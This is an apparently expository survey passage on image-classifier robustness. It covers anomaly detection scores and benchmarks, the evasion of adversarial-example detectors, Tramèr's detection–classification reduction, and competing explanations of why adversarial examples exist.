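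Perturbations made using a robust network can mislead people, but the network does not necessarily classify images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested this with 1,008 images on which two models preferred opposite classes. Ten people judged each image without knowing that the two labels came from competing models. They agreed with one another more than with the models. This test is harder than checking whether a perturbation affects people at all, because the images were designed to expose disagreements between models that might score similarly on ordinary photographs.

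## Anomaly detection for image classifiers

An ordinary classifier assigns one of its labels to every image, even an image of something that none of the labels describe. An anomaly detector computes an anomaly score for each image and flags the image if the score reaches a threshold, so that a person or a more cautious system can handle it instead.

What the detector should flag depends on the task. Consider a CIFAR-10 classifier, which knows dogs but not apples:

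- An apple belongs to a new class. The detector should flag it, because every available label is wrong.
- A dog in fog is a shifted version of a known class. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the field's main benchmark, argue that the detector should accept it and the classifier should call it a dog.
- A dog that an attacker has altered also belongs to a known class, and may look exactly like a training picture. The detector should flag it if the classifier would get it wrong.

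Researchers developed most of the scores below to detect images from classes not seen in training, though some researchers also tested them on adversarial attacks. A score that works well for one task may not work well for another.

### The maximum softmax probability

The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, took the largest softmax probability and reversed its sign, so that an unsure classifier gives a high anomaly score:

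S(x) = −maxᵢ pᵢ(x)

A classifier's confidence can help detect unfamiliar images even though its probabilities are misleading, because detection only requires that familiar and unfamiliar images tend to get different scores. An MNIST network had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but a randomly chosen digit still scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. Confidence also helps to find ordinary classification errors, because networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong.

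### AUROC, AUPR and FPR95

The 90% in that comparison is an AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random anomaly above a random normal input. Suppose four normal images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and two anomalies score 0.5 and 0.9. The anomaly scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs of one anomaly and one normal image, so the AUROC is 87.5%. Random guessing gives 50%. AUROC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs flagged as the threshold varies.

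AUPR is the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of alarms that are real) against the share of anomalies caught. FPR95 is an error rate at a single threshold, but papers define it in two opposite ways. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) sets the threshold to catch 95% of anomalies and reports the share of normal inputs flagged. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) sets it to accept 95% of normal inputs and reports the share of anomalies accepted. Readers cannot compare the two figures because they are measured at different thresholds.

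A detector can have good values on these measures and still be of little use when anomalies are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is anomalous, and the detector catches 95% of anomalies but flags 20% of normal inputs. Among 100,000 inputs there are 100 anomalies and 99,900 normal inputs, so the detector gives

0.95 × 100 = 95 true alarms

0.20 × 99,900 = 19,980 false alarms

Only one alarm in 211 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than about 0.1% of normal inputs. AUROC does not change with the share of anomalies, so it does not show this problem. AUPR does change, but it shows the problem accurately only if the test set has a realistic share of anomalies. Hendrycks and colleagues used one anomaly for every five normal inputs, far more than many real systems would encounter.

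### Energy

Softmax discards information because it depends only on the differences between the class scores z. Class scores of 12, 4 and 4 give the top class a probability of 99.93%, and so do scores of 6, −2 and −2. Liu and colleagues proposed a score that distinguishes the two cases, called the energy:

E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ/T)

With the temperature T set to 1, the energies are about −12 and −6. A higher energy means a more anomalous picture. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a network trained on CIFAR-10 had a confidence of 1.00 on a CIFAR-10 test image and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11 respectively.

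Liu and colleagues say that energy is "theoretically aligned with the probability density" of the inputs, but ordinary training does not guarantee this. Cross-entropy depends only on the softmax probabilities, and adding a constant to all of an image's class scores changes its energy but not those probabilities. Two networks can therefore have the same training loss and quite different energies, so the case for using energy to detect anomalies has to come from experiments.

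The results depend on the measure. On average over six sets of anomalies, using energy cut the share of anomalies accepted by a CIFAR-10 network from 51.04% to 33.01%, at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images. But average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%, and it fell on two of the six sets, so the improvement was concentrated around the chosen threshold.

*TriScore* (2026) identifies another weakness. Some classes score systematically higher than others on normal images, regardless of the evidence in a particular image, and this affects the energy. *TriScore* subtracts each class's average score before computing the energy, then combines the result with two other signals.

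### Mahalanobis distance

Another approach measures how far a picture lies from the training data. It uses the network's features, h(x), which are usually the outputs of the layer just before the class scores. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) computes the average features μₖ of each class k and a table Σ that describes how features vary within classes. The anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

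S(x) = minₖ (h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ)

The table Σ makes the distance depend on how much each feature normally varies. Suppose one feature has a variance of 4 and another, unrelated to it, has a variance of 0.25. A deviation of 2 adds 4/4 = 1 to the score in the first but 4/0.25 = 16 in the second, where such a deviation is much rarer. The original method also nudges each picture towards its nearest class before scoring it, and combines the scores from several layers.

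*Mahalanobis++* (2025) changes one step by dividing each feature vector by its length, both when fitting the averages and Σ and when scoring new pictures. Two pictures whose feature vectors point in the same direction then get the same score, even if one vector is twice as long as the other. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that the method has no settings to tune. This is an advantage because researchers have often tuned detectors on the same anomalies they used to test them.

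### Outlier exposure

All of these scores can work with a network that has never seen an anomaly. Outlier exposure instead trains the network on examples of them. Hendrycks and colleagues took an existing classifier and trained it further to be accurate on normal images and undecided on a large set of unrelated ones:

minimise: average of −log p_y(x) over normal images + λ · average of H(u, p(x′)) over outliers

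Here H(u, p) = −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution u over all K classes and the network's probabilities p. It is smallest when every class has a probability of 1/K. For images, Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5.

Training the detector on outlier images reduced the share of normal images it flagged when it caught 95% of anomalies, from 34.9% to 9.5% with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and from 62.7% to 38.5% with CIFAR-100. The outliers came from a large collection of small web images and did not include the test anomalies. A network that classified house numbers learned to flag emojis after training with photographs of natural scenes and objects as outliers. The outliers needed to be varied. When they were noisy copies of images, the network memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other anomalies.

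Even the 9.5% false-positive rate would produce about 9,490 false alarms in the example of 100,000 inputs, so outlier exposure roughly halves the number of false alarms there but does not solve the base-rate problem.

Liu and colleagues used outliers differently, training the network to give them high energy and normal images low energy. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal solution to this training problem is equivalent to a classifier that separates the normal training data from those outliers. The theorem does not determine how the network treats other anomalies, which depends on how well it generalises. Tests on OpenOOD suggest that it generalises best to anomalies similar to the outliers.

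### OpenOOD's near and far anomalies

Papers on anomaly detection long used different test sets, which made their results hard to compare. OpenOOD re-ran the methods on the same test sets. The first *OpenOOD* paper (2022) divided anomalies into "near" sets, which differ from the normal data only in what they show, and "far" sets, which also differ obviously in style. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far sets include digits, textures and scenes.

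Version 1.5, by Zhang and colleagues, covers about 40 methods and adds large-scale ImageNet tests. It also uses separate groups of anomalies for training, tuning and the final test, with no classes in common. The table gives AUROC for six methods. KNN compares an image's features with those of the most similar training images, and ASH sets most of the signals in a late layer to zero before scoring.

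| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.03% | 90.73% | 76.02% | 85.23% |
| Energy | 87.58% | 91.21% | 75.89% | 89.47% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.20% | 89.72% | 55.44% | 74.25% |
| KNN | 90.64% | 92.96% | 71.10% | 90.18% |
| ASH | 75.27% | 78.49% | 78.17% | 95.74% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.82% | 96.00% | not tested | not tested |

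No method was best in every setting. ASH was the best of these on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, and it did much worse on transformers than on the convolutional network in the table. The 2016 baseline did slightly better than energy on near anomalies in both datasets. Progress had come mostly on far anomalies, which earlier papers had used most often.

On ImageNet, near anomalies are harder to detect than far ones by construction, so the gap between them needs careful interpretation. Zhang and colleagues could not sort the anomalies clearly by meaning across 1,000 varied classes, so they sorted them by how difficult they were for existing detectors to identify. On CIFAR-10, where they sorted anomalies by content, the gap was usually only a few points.

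Outlier exposure had the best score on near anomalies for CIFAR-100, 88.30%, but Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training outliers that resembled one of the near test sets. On far anomalies it scored 81.41%, below several methods that used no outliers. The researchers left it out of the full ImageNet test because suitable outliers that did not overlap with the test anomalies were hard to find.

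Zhang and colleagues also tested whether detectors accept shifted versions of known classes as normal. They added corrupted images from ImageNet-C, artistic renditions from ImageNet-R and newly collected photographs to the normal ImageNet data. The near AUROC of most methods fell by more than ten points, and the softmax baseline's fell from 76.02% to 60.79%. The detectors often flagged images of known classes because their style had changed.

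Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person would not call a blurry dog an unknown animal. But the classifier correctly labelled only 54.35% of the enlarged set of normal images, compared with 76.18% of the original set. An operator who wants to know when to distrust a label would welcome an alarm on a blurry dog that the classifier calls a cat, but OpenOOD's score counts that alarm as an error.

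### Methods of 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors often build on models trained on much more data than ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues found that a classifier built on DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images, detected both near and far anomalies better than an ImageNet-trained network of the same design. CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions, also detected far anomalies better but gave mixed results on near ones.

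CLIP lets a designer describe the unknown in words. A common method proceeds as follows:

1. Write a text for each known class, such as "a photo of a dog".
2. Choose many "negative" texts that name other things.
3. Measure the similarity s between the picture and every text.
4. Compute the known classes' share of the total, and flag the picture if the share is low:

known share = Σ exp(s/τ) over known texts / Σ exp(s/τ) over all texts

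The constant τ controls how strongly the best matches dominate. The result also depends on the choice of negative texts, which *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) examines. With ImageNet as the normal data, its method has an AUROC of 84.16% on NINCO, one of OpenOOD's two near sets. The best near score in the 2023 study was 82.16%, from ASH on a network trained with heavily altered images, but that figure averages NINCO with the other near set, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The new method's FPR95 on NINCO is 60.90%, which means it misjudges that share of one kind of input (normal or anomalous, depending on the definition) when it judges 95% of the other kind correctly.

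The same method distinguishes CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 91.81%. Its near-OOD AUROC is the best in its own comparison, but outlier exposure averaged 94.82% on OpenOOD's near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 in 2023. A vision-language model is therefore not an obvious improvement when a designer can train on suitable outliers.

OpenOOD remains a standard test. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) uses OpenOOD to compare its detector with 22 earlier ones, taking figures from the leaderboard and the original papers. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) keeps OpenOOD's near and far sets and adds an "extreme" group, which for ImageNet is handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. Extreme anomalies can reveal odd weaknesses in a detector, but detectors have more room to improve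 on near anomalies.

### When the unknown classes are not unknown

The quality of an anomaly detection benchmark depends on how well it separates known classes from unknown ones. Critics object that many supposed anomalies show known classes or belong to classes the network has already learned about.

Mislabelled test images lower the best possible score. Suppose 10% of the supposed anomalies in fact show known classes. A perfect detector would score them like any other normal picture, so each would have only an even chance of outscoring a normal one:

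0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%

A detector with an AUROC above 95% on this test would be responding to something other than class, such as the camera or image compression. For the CIFAR tests, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 overlapping images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from a set of scenes. They chose NINCO partly because its makers had selected its images by hand. They also excluded two older test sets whose images had obvious resizing artefacts. One of these, LSUN-Resize, was among the six sets on which Liu and colleagues had tested the energy score.

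*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) found the opposite mistake in ImageNet's validation set, the usual source of normal images. It collects 655 images from that set that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. They are only 1.3% of the 50,000 images, but they affect strict thresholds. A detector that accepts 95% of the validation set flags the other 2,500 images. Up to 655 of those flags could be correct, but the benchmark counts all 2,500 as false alarms.

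A detector can look better than it is when its training data overlaps with the test anomalies. In the first version of OpenOOD, the outliers available for training shared classes with the test anomalies, which turned detection into ordinary classification. Large pretrained models have the same problem. OpenOOD's larger near set for ImageNet comes from ImageNet-21K, so a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K has seen labelled examples of the "unknown" classes. CLIP has probably seen captioned pictures of many of them too. CLIP's scores may still predict how well it flags familiar objects missing from a list of labels, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would flag objects that nobody has photographed.

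A detector can learn to recognise the source of an image, even when the normal and anomalous images share no classes. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) attributes one inflated detection gain to this. Taking both sets of images from the same source, as OpenOOD does with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, reduces the risk.

### Ten detectors of adversarial examples

Detecting attacks seemed easier than resisting them, since a detector does not have to work out the correct label. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who does not know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how it works but not its trained weights.

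Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against an attacker unaware of them. Against an attacker with full knowledge, all ten failed. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

One group of detectors used a second network trained to recognise adversarial examples. On MNIST, one of these caught 98% of attacks made without knowledge of it. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner joined the classifier and the detector into a single network with an extra class, "adversarial", whose score was

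(z_D + 1) · maxᵢ zᵢ

where z_D is the detector's output, positive if it suspects an attack. The extra class wins exactly when the detector would raise an alarm (provided the largest class score is positive). An ordinary attack on the joint network, aimed at one of the original classes, therefore has to fool both parts. It always succeeded, and the average ℓ₂ change was only about 10% larger than without the detector.

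Another detector modelled the features of each class and flagged images with improbable features, much as the Mahalanobis score does. On CIFAR-10, it assigned 80% of adversarial examples a higher probability than the originals.

The most resistant detector repeatedly switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the predictions agreed. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of its images. They then optimised each image to fool many versions of the network at once, each with different random parts switched off, and 98% escaped detection. The detector did make attacks harder, since on CIFAR-10 they needed changes about five times larger than for an undefended network, though these were still invisible.

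Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known property always distinguishes adversarial examples from natural images. They recommended reporting the share of attacks caught when the detector flags 1% of normal images. That 1% rate is lower than most FPR95 figures, but it would still produce 999 false alarms in the example of 100,000 inputs.

### Tramèr's reduction

A mathematical result also gives reason to doubt strong claims about detection. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2, with at least the same robust accuracy. A detector is robust on an image if it labels the original correctly without flagging it, and either flags or correctly labels every version altered by at most ε.

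The classifier receives a picture x̂, which an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2 from the original x:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it flags x̂, search all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector does not flag, and return that picture's label.
3. If there is no such picture, guess.

If the detector is robust on x, the search must succeed, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different picture x′, but x′ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The detector is robust over that distance, so its label for x′ is correct. A label returned in the first step is correct for the same reason.

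The theorem lets researchers check a detector against the better-tested results for classifiers. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. The reported results for one of the 12, the 2018 Mahalanobis method, implied at least 81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 20/255 with detection, and therefore 81% at 10/255 without it. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 59%. In 2025, the transformer of Wu and colleagues still reached only 74.97%, at the easier budget of 8/255. Most of the detectors had never been tested against a serious adaptive attack, which is the most likely explanation for such high claims.

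Certified results closely match the theorem. The best certified classifier in the comparison reached 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

An efficient detector could still exist without an efficient robust classifier, because the reduction's second step exhaustively searches the inputs near an image, which is impractical for a deep network. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely to explain the published claims, since a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does, but he does not prove it. The theorem also does not carry over to patches, because it requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of a patch's size, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not obey it.

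Detection can still help. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust to perturbations of size ε/2 can be turned into a computationally inefficient detector robust to perturbations of size ε. The option to decline an image can therefore double the perturbation size a defence withstands. However, this detector also flags every unaltered image on which the classifier is not robust. For the 2024 record network, that would be about a fifth of the images it now labels correctly.

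### Anomalies optimised to look normal

The anomalies in the OpenOOD tests are not designed to evade the detector. An attacker can take an unfamiliar image and use a gradient attack such as PGD to lower its anomaly score until the detector accepts it.

An attacker can disguise an anomaly from the softmax baseline by making the classifier confident in any class, from an energy detector by raising the class scores, and from a Mahalanobis distance detector by moving the features towards the average of some class. Inkawhich and colleagues (2023), cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that such attacks easily defeat existing detectors. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) reports that strong detectors of near anomalies are vulnerable too. An attacker can also make the detector flag normal pictures, so adding a detector gives the attacker a second target.

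The proposed defences adapt adversarial training and certification. Hein and colleagues (2019) searched near noise images for the pictures a network classified most confidently, and trained the network to give low confidence on them. Bitterwolf and colleagues (2020) used interval bounds to prove an upper limit on a network's confidence for every image in a small region around an anomaly.

Both defences assume that the attacker stays close to a starting picture. This assumption suits anomaly detection less well than it suits adversarial examples, because an anomaly often has no correct label to preserve. An attacker who only wants the system to accept a meaningless picture, like the thief with the stolen phone, can try any possible image. Tramèr's theorem does not cover this attacker either, because it concerns small changes to pictures that the detector already labels correctly.

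## Explanations of why adversarial examples exist

Researchers still disagree about why networks have adversarial examples. The four most influential explanations are that networks behave almost linearly in high-dimensional spaces, that geometry limits every classifier, that training sets are too small, and that networks rely on patterns that are useful but fragile. A fifth, from 2026, concerns the huge variety of meaningless images that networks classify with high confidence.

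### Near-linear behaviour in many dimensions

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, so thousands of invisible changes to pixels add up to a large change in a class score. If this were the whole explanation, an attack that takes one step along the gradient would be nearly as effective as one that takes many short steps, and less linear networks would be harder to attack.

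The success of FGSM, a one-step attack, supports the idea that adversarial examples exist because classifiers are too linear, but PGD, which takes many short steps, is clearly stronger. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) add in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that less linear classifiers are no more robust. The k-winners-take-all defence is an extreme example, since it is highly irregular and an adaptive attack still broke it.

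Linearity and many dimensions also do not guarantee vulnerability. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes CIFAR-sized images that are all white or all black, with pixel values close to +1 or −1. A linear classifier can label them correctly even if an attacker shifts every value by up to 0.9, because the evidence for the right answer adds up over the 3,072 values, as the attacker's changes do. Linearity therefore explains how small changes accumulate, but not why networks trained on photographs give so much weight to patterns that small changes can reverse.

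### Geometric limits on every classifier

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. Even networks with extremely low error rates misclassified some points close to typical ones. This happens because, in high dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near any region that covers a modest share of it, a property called concentration of measure.

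Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of a sphere of radius 1. The errors are farthest from the other points if they form a single round cap. In 500 dimensions, any one coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of 1/√500, and 1% of points exceed 2.33 times that value. The cap therefore starts at

2.33 / √500 ≈ 0.104

Half of all points lie within about this distance of an error, although two random points are typically 1.41 apart. Any other arrangement of the errors would make the distance no larger. Reducing the error rate to one in a hundred million increases the distance to only about 0.25.

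Two other 2018 papers extended such arguments to distributions that resemble images more closely. Shafahi and colleagues assumed that the images of each class are widely spread over the possible pixel values, while Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi assumed that a smooth generator produces the images from random codes. Both papers derived limits on robustness that apply to every classifier, so no training method can exceed them if their assumptions hold.

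Human vision is the hardest case for these theorems. People also classify images, yet most attacks within the usual CIFAR-10 budget do not fool them, so either photographs violate the theorems' assumptions or the limit lies above that budget. The measurements of dimension below support the first explanation, because they indicate that photographs of one class are far from widely spread. Ilyas and colleagues also object that researchers have trained reasonably robust networks on standard datasets, which a severe limit would rule out.

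### Too little data

Schmidt and colleagues (2018) showed that a training set can be large enough for accuracy but too small for robustness. Suppose images in one class follow a fixed pattern of 3,072 values, each +1 or −1, and images in the other class follow the reverse pattern. Each value in an image also has random noise added, with a standard deviation of 4.

1. Take a single training image from the first class and use its values as the weights w of a linear classifier.
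2. New images of that class score 3,072 on average, with a standard deviation of about 940. The sign is right more than 99.9% of the time.
3. An attacker who shifts every value by 0.5 lowers the score by 0.5 × Σ|wᵢ| ≈ 5,050, which makes about 98% of the answers wrong.
4. Now use the average of 16 training images as the weights. Their noise falls from 4 to 1, and the same attack costs only about 1,790. The remaining score of about 1,280 is four times its standard deviation, so nearly every answer survives.

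If a classifier learns its weights from one image, they consist mostly of that image's noise. The noise largely cancels out on ordinary new images, but an attacker can align the perturbation with it. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in a model of this kind, every learning method needs more data for robustness than for ordinary accuracy.

If this explanation is right, adversarial training should improve with more images, and it does improve when extra photographs or synthetic images are added. The explanation does not imply that more data would make classifiers robust under ordinary training. CLIP is still vulnerable despite its massive training set.

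The strongest evidence against the theory suggests that perturbations contain real information about the classes. If an attack exploited only accidental noise in one training set, another network trained on the perturbations would learn nothing useful about new images.

### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues argue that perturbations often do contain such information. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is

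useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero

robustly useful if the average of [ min y · f(x + δ) over permitted δ ] is above zero

A useful, non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards every useful feature, whether or not people can see it. The theory therefore predicts that a network could learn the real classes from adversarial perturbations alone.

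To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or always the next class in the list, so that every cat has the target "deer".
3. Use PGD with an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5 to make the network see the target class.
4. Label the altered image with the target class. People see a cat with the label "deer".
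5. Train a new network only on these images, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The next-class result is the most striking, because a network that learned what people see in those images would call every cat a deer and score close to 0%. The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because the subset merges 203 original classes into nine, and 118 of the 203 are dogs, so always answering "dog" could score about 58%.

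In another experiment, they tried to remove the fragile features. For each training image, they took a different, randomly chosen image and altered it until an adversarially trained network produced nearly the same internal features for both. They gave the altered image the training image's label and used ordinary training on the resulting dataset. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network's features.

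| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ₂ attack, ε = 0.25 | ℓ₂ attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from ordinary features | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from robust features | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Rebuilding only the training images made classifiers partly robust under ordinary training, so the data contribute to vulnerability as well as the training method. At ε = 0.5, these classifiers had less than a third of the robustness of adversarially trained ones.

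The theory also explains transfer between networks, since different networks trained on similar data would learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

### Replies to the experiment

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper in August 2019, with answers from its authors. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether the new networks had learned from fragile features. With random targets, an attack can slightly strengthen visible features of the target class, which then become weak but genuine clues. A linear classifier restricted to ten provably robust features reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-target set, so this leakage could account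 for a good part of the 63.3%. After training on the next-class set, it scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so the next-class result is much stronger evidence for fragile features.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images it misclassified. A new network trained only on these images and their wrong labels reached 49.7%. In another experiment, a network trained on clothing pictures that an MNIST network had labelled as digits classified digits with 91.04% accuracy. Wallace concluded that the labels leak information about the network that produced them, and that training on them is a form of distillation.

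Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the new network acquires the old one's features, but said this was their own hypothesis. Copying features would produce accuracy on new images only if those features were useful. However, Wallace's results show that learning from apparently wrong labels is not by itself evidence of anything specific to adversarial examples.

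Nakkiran's comment posed the clearest challenge. He looked for perturbations that fool one network f but leave ten similar networks f₁, …, f₁₀ correct, by minimising

L(f, x, target) + average of L(fᵢ, x, correct label)

He then repeated the next-class experiment. In the table, "true labels" is the new network's accuracy on ordinary test images. "Shifted labels" is how often it predicts the class after the correct one, as it would if it had learned the visible content of the training images.

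| Attack | Fools original network | Transfers to new network | True labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ₂ | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ₂ | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the original network almost every time, but a new network trained on the perturbed images learned nothing about the true classes. Some adversarial examples are therefore quirks of a single network, which Nakkiran calls bugs. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed otherwise, and that fixing such bugs would still leave the fragile features. They also saw the result as further support for their account of transfer, since the perturbations that did not transfer were also useless for training.

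Engstrom and colleagues found that networks trained on their next-class images learned the fragile features better than the visible ones. In Nakkiran's ℓ∞ PGD experiment, networks learned the visible features better, by 40.4% to 23.7%, so which features are learned better depends on the attack.

Nakkiran also made a classifier vulnerable using data in which he saw no fragile features. He gave 10% of his black and white images the wrong label and trained a network until it had memorised nearly all of them. Changes of 0.01 then flipped the network's prediction for almost every test image, although stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier.

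The definition of a fragile feature is the theory's weakest part. Nakkiran calls it vacuous because every dataset, including his black and white images, has features that meet it. Goh similarly objects that one can build a "fragile" feature by adding a useless fragile pattern to a robust one. Engstrom and colleagues accept this but point out that such mixtures could not explain the next-class result, because the attack would reverse only the useless part.

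It is also unclear what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless patterns in the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether a network could learn good general representations from fragile features alone, which should be possible if they are as useful as ordinary ones.

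### Fragile features and training-data privacy

Relying on features that people cannot see may help protect the privacy of training data. In a model inversion attack, someone with full access to a face-recognition network tries to reconstruct what the people in its training data look like. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) argue in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* that these attacks work less well on networks that rely on fragile features, because such features contain little visually meaningful information.

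Torp and colleagues measured leakage as the share of reconstructions that a separate network matched to the right person. Across 18 networks, some undefended and some with privacy defences, a linear formula based mainly on robust accuracy explained about 93% of the variation in leakage. Networks that leaked less were easier to fool. However, the formula had four variables and was fitted to only 18 networks. All of them had zero robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, so the researchers used budgets of 0.0025 or less, which is smaller than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The relationship also did not hold for defences that suppress the attack's gradients.

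An experiment provides stronger evidence. Torp and colleagues reversed adversarial training by rewarding the network for giving an attacked image the attacker's chosen label y′:

L(θ, x, y) + λ · min L(θ, x + δ, y′) over permitted δ

They randomly assigned five of ten networks to this training. Leakage was 84% with ordinary training and 6.5% with the new method. Because the assignment was random, the difference shows that the new method reduces leakage, but it does not prove that fragile features are the reason. The method might also disturb the gradients that an inversion attack follows. If Torp and colleagues are right, making a face-recognition network more robust would also make its training data easier to reconstruct.

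### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues explain adversarial examples by the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class c. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class:

PM(c) = { x ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

They collect images from it as follows:

1. Start with an image of uniform random noise.
2. Change the pixel values in the direction that raises log p(c | x).
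3. Cut off any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until p(c | x) exceeds 0.9, then keep the image.

They estimate the set's dimension from up to a million such images, using two measures. The participation ratio depends on the variances λ₁, …, λₙ of the images along their principal directions:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

If 20 directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 20. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, because the directions with less variance contribute less.

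The two-nearest-neighbour measure estimates the dimension d of a set of images by dividing each image's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, the share of these ratios above a value μ is μ⁻ᵈ. About 44% exceed 1.5 in two dimensions, but only 0.03% do in 20. The number of images needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with d, so the measure gives only a lower bound for large sets.

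| Images | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Undefended network | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks | about 250 | at least about 150 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", CIFAR-sized images | 2,650 | at least 412 |

Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. Salvatore and colleagues therefore conclude that networks classify exponentially more images as cats than people do, and that this set is so large that it comes close to every other image. They argue that robustness "cannot be attained without dimensional alignment" between networks and people.

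As predicted, the more robust of 18 CIFAR-10 networks had lower-dimensional manifolds, and random noise lay farther from the manifolds with fewer dimensions. The average squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds and fell towards zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same pattern, while an undefended one had a participation ratio (a measure of dimension) above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528.

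Most of the collected images looked like noise, including all those from a network with 43.21% robust accuracy. But some images from a network with 71.07% robust accuracy were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer, and the participation ratios for these classes were only 140, 133 and 80.

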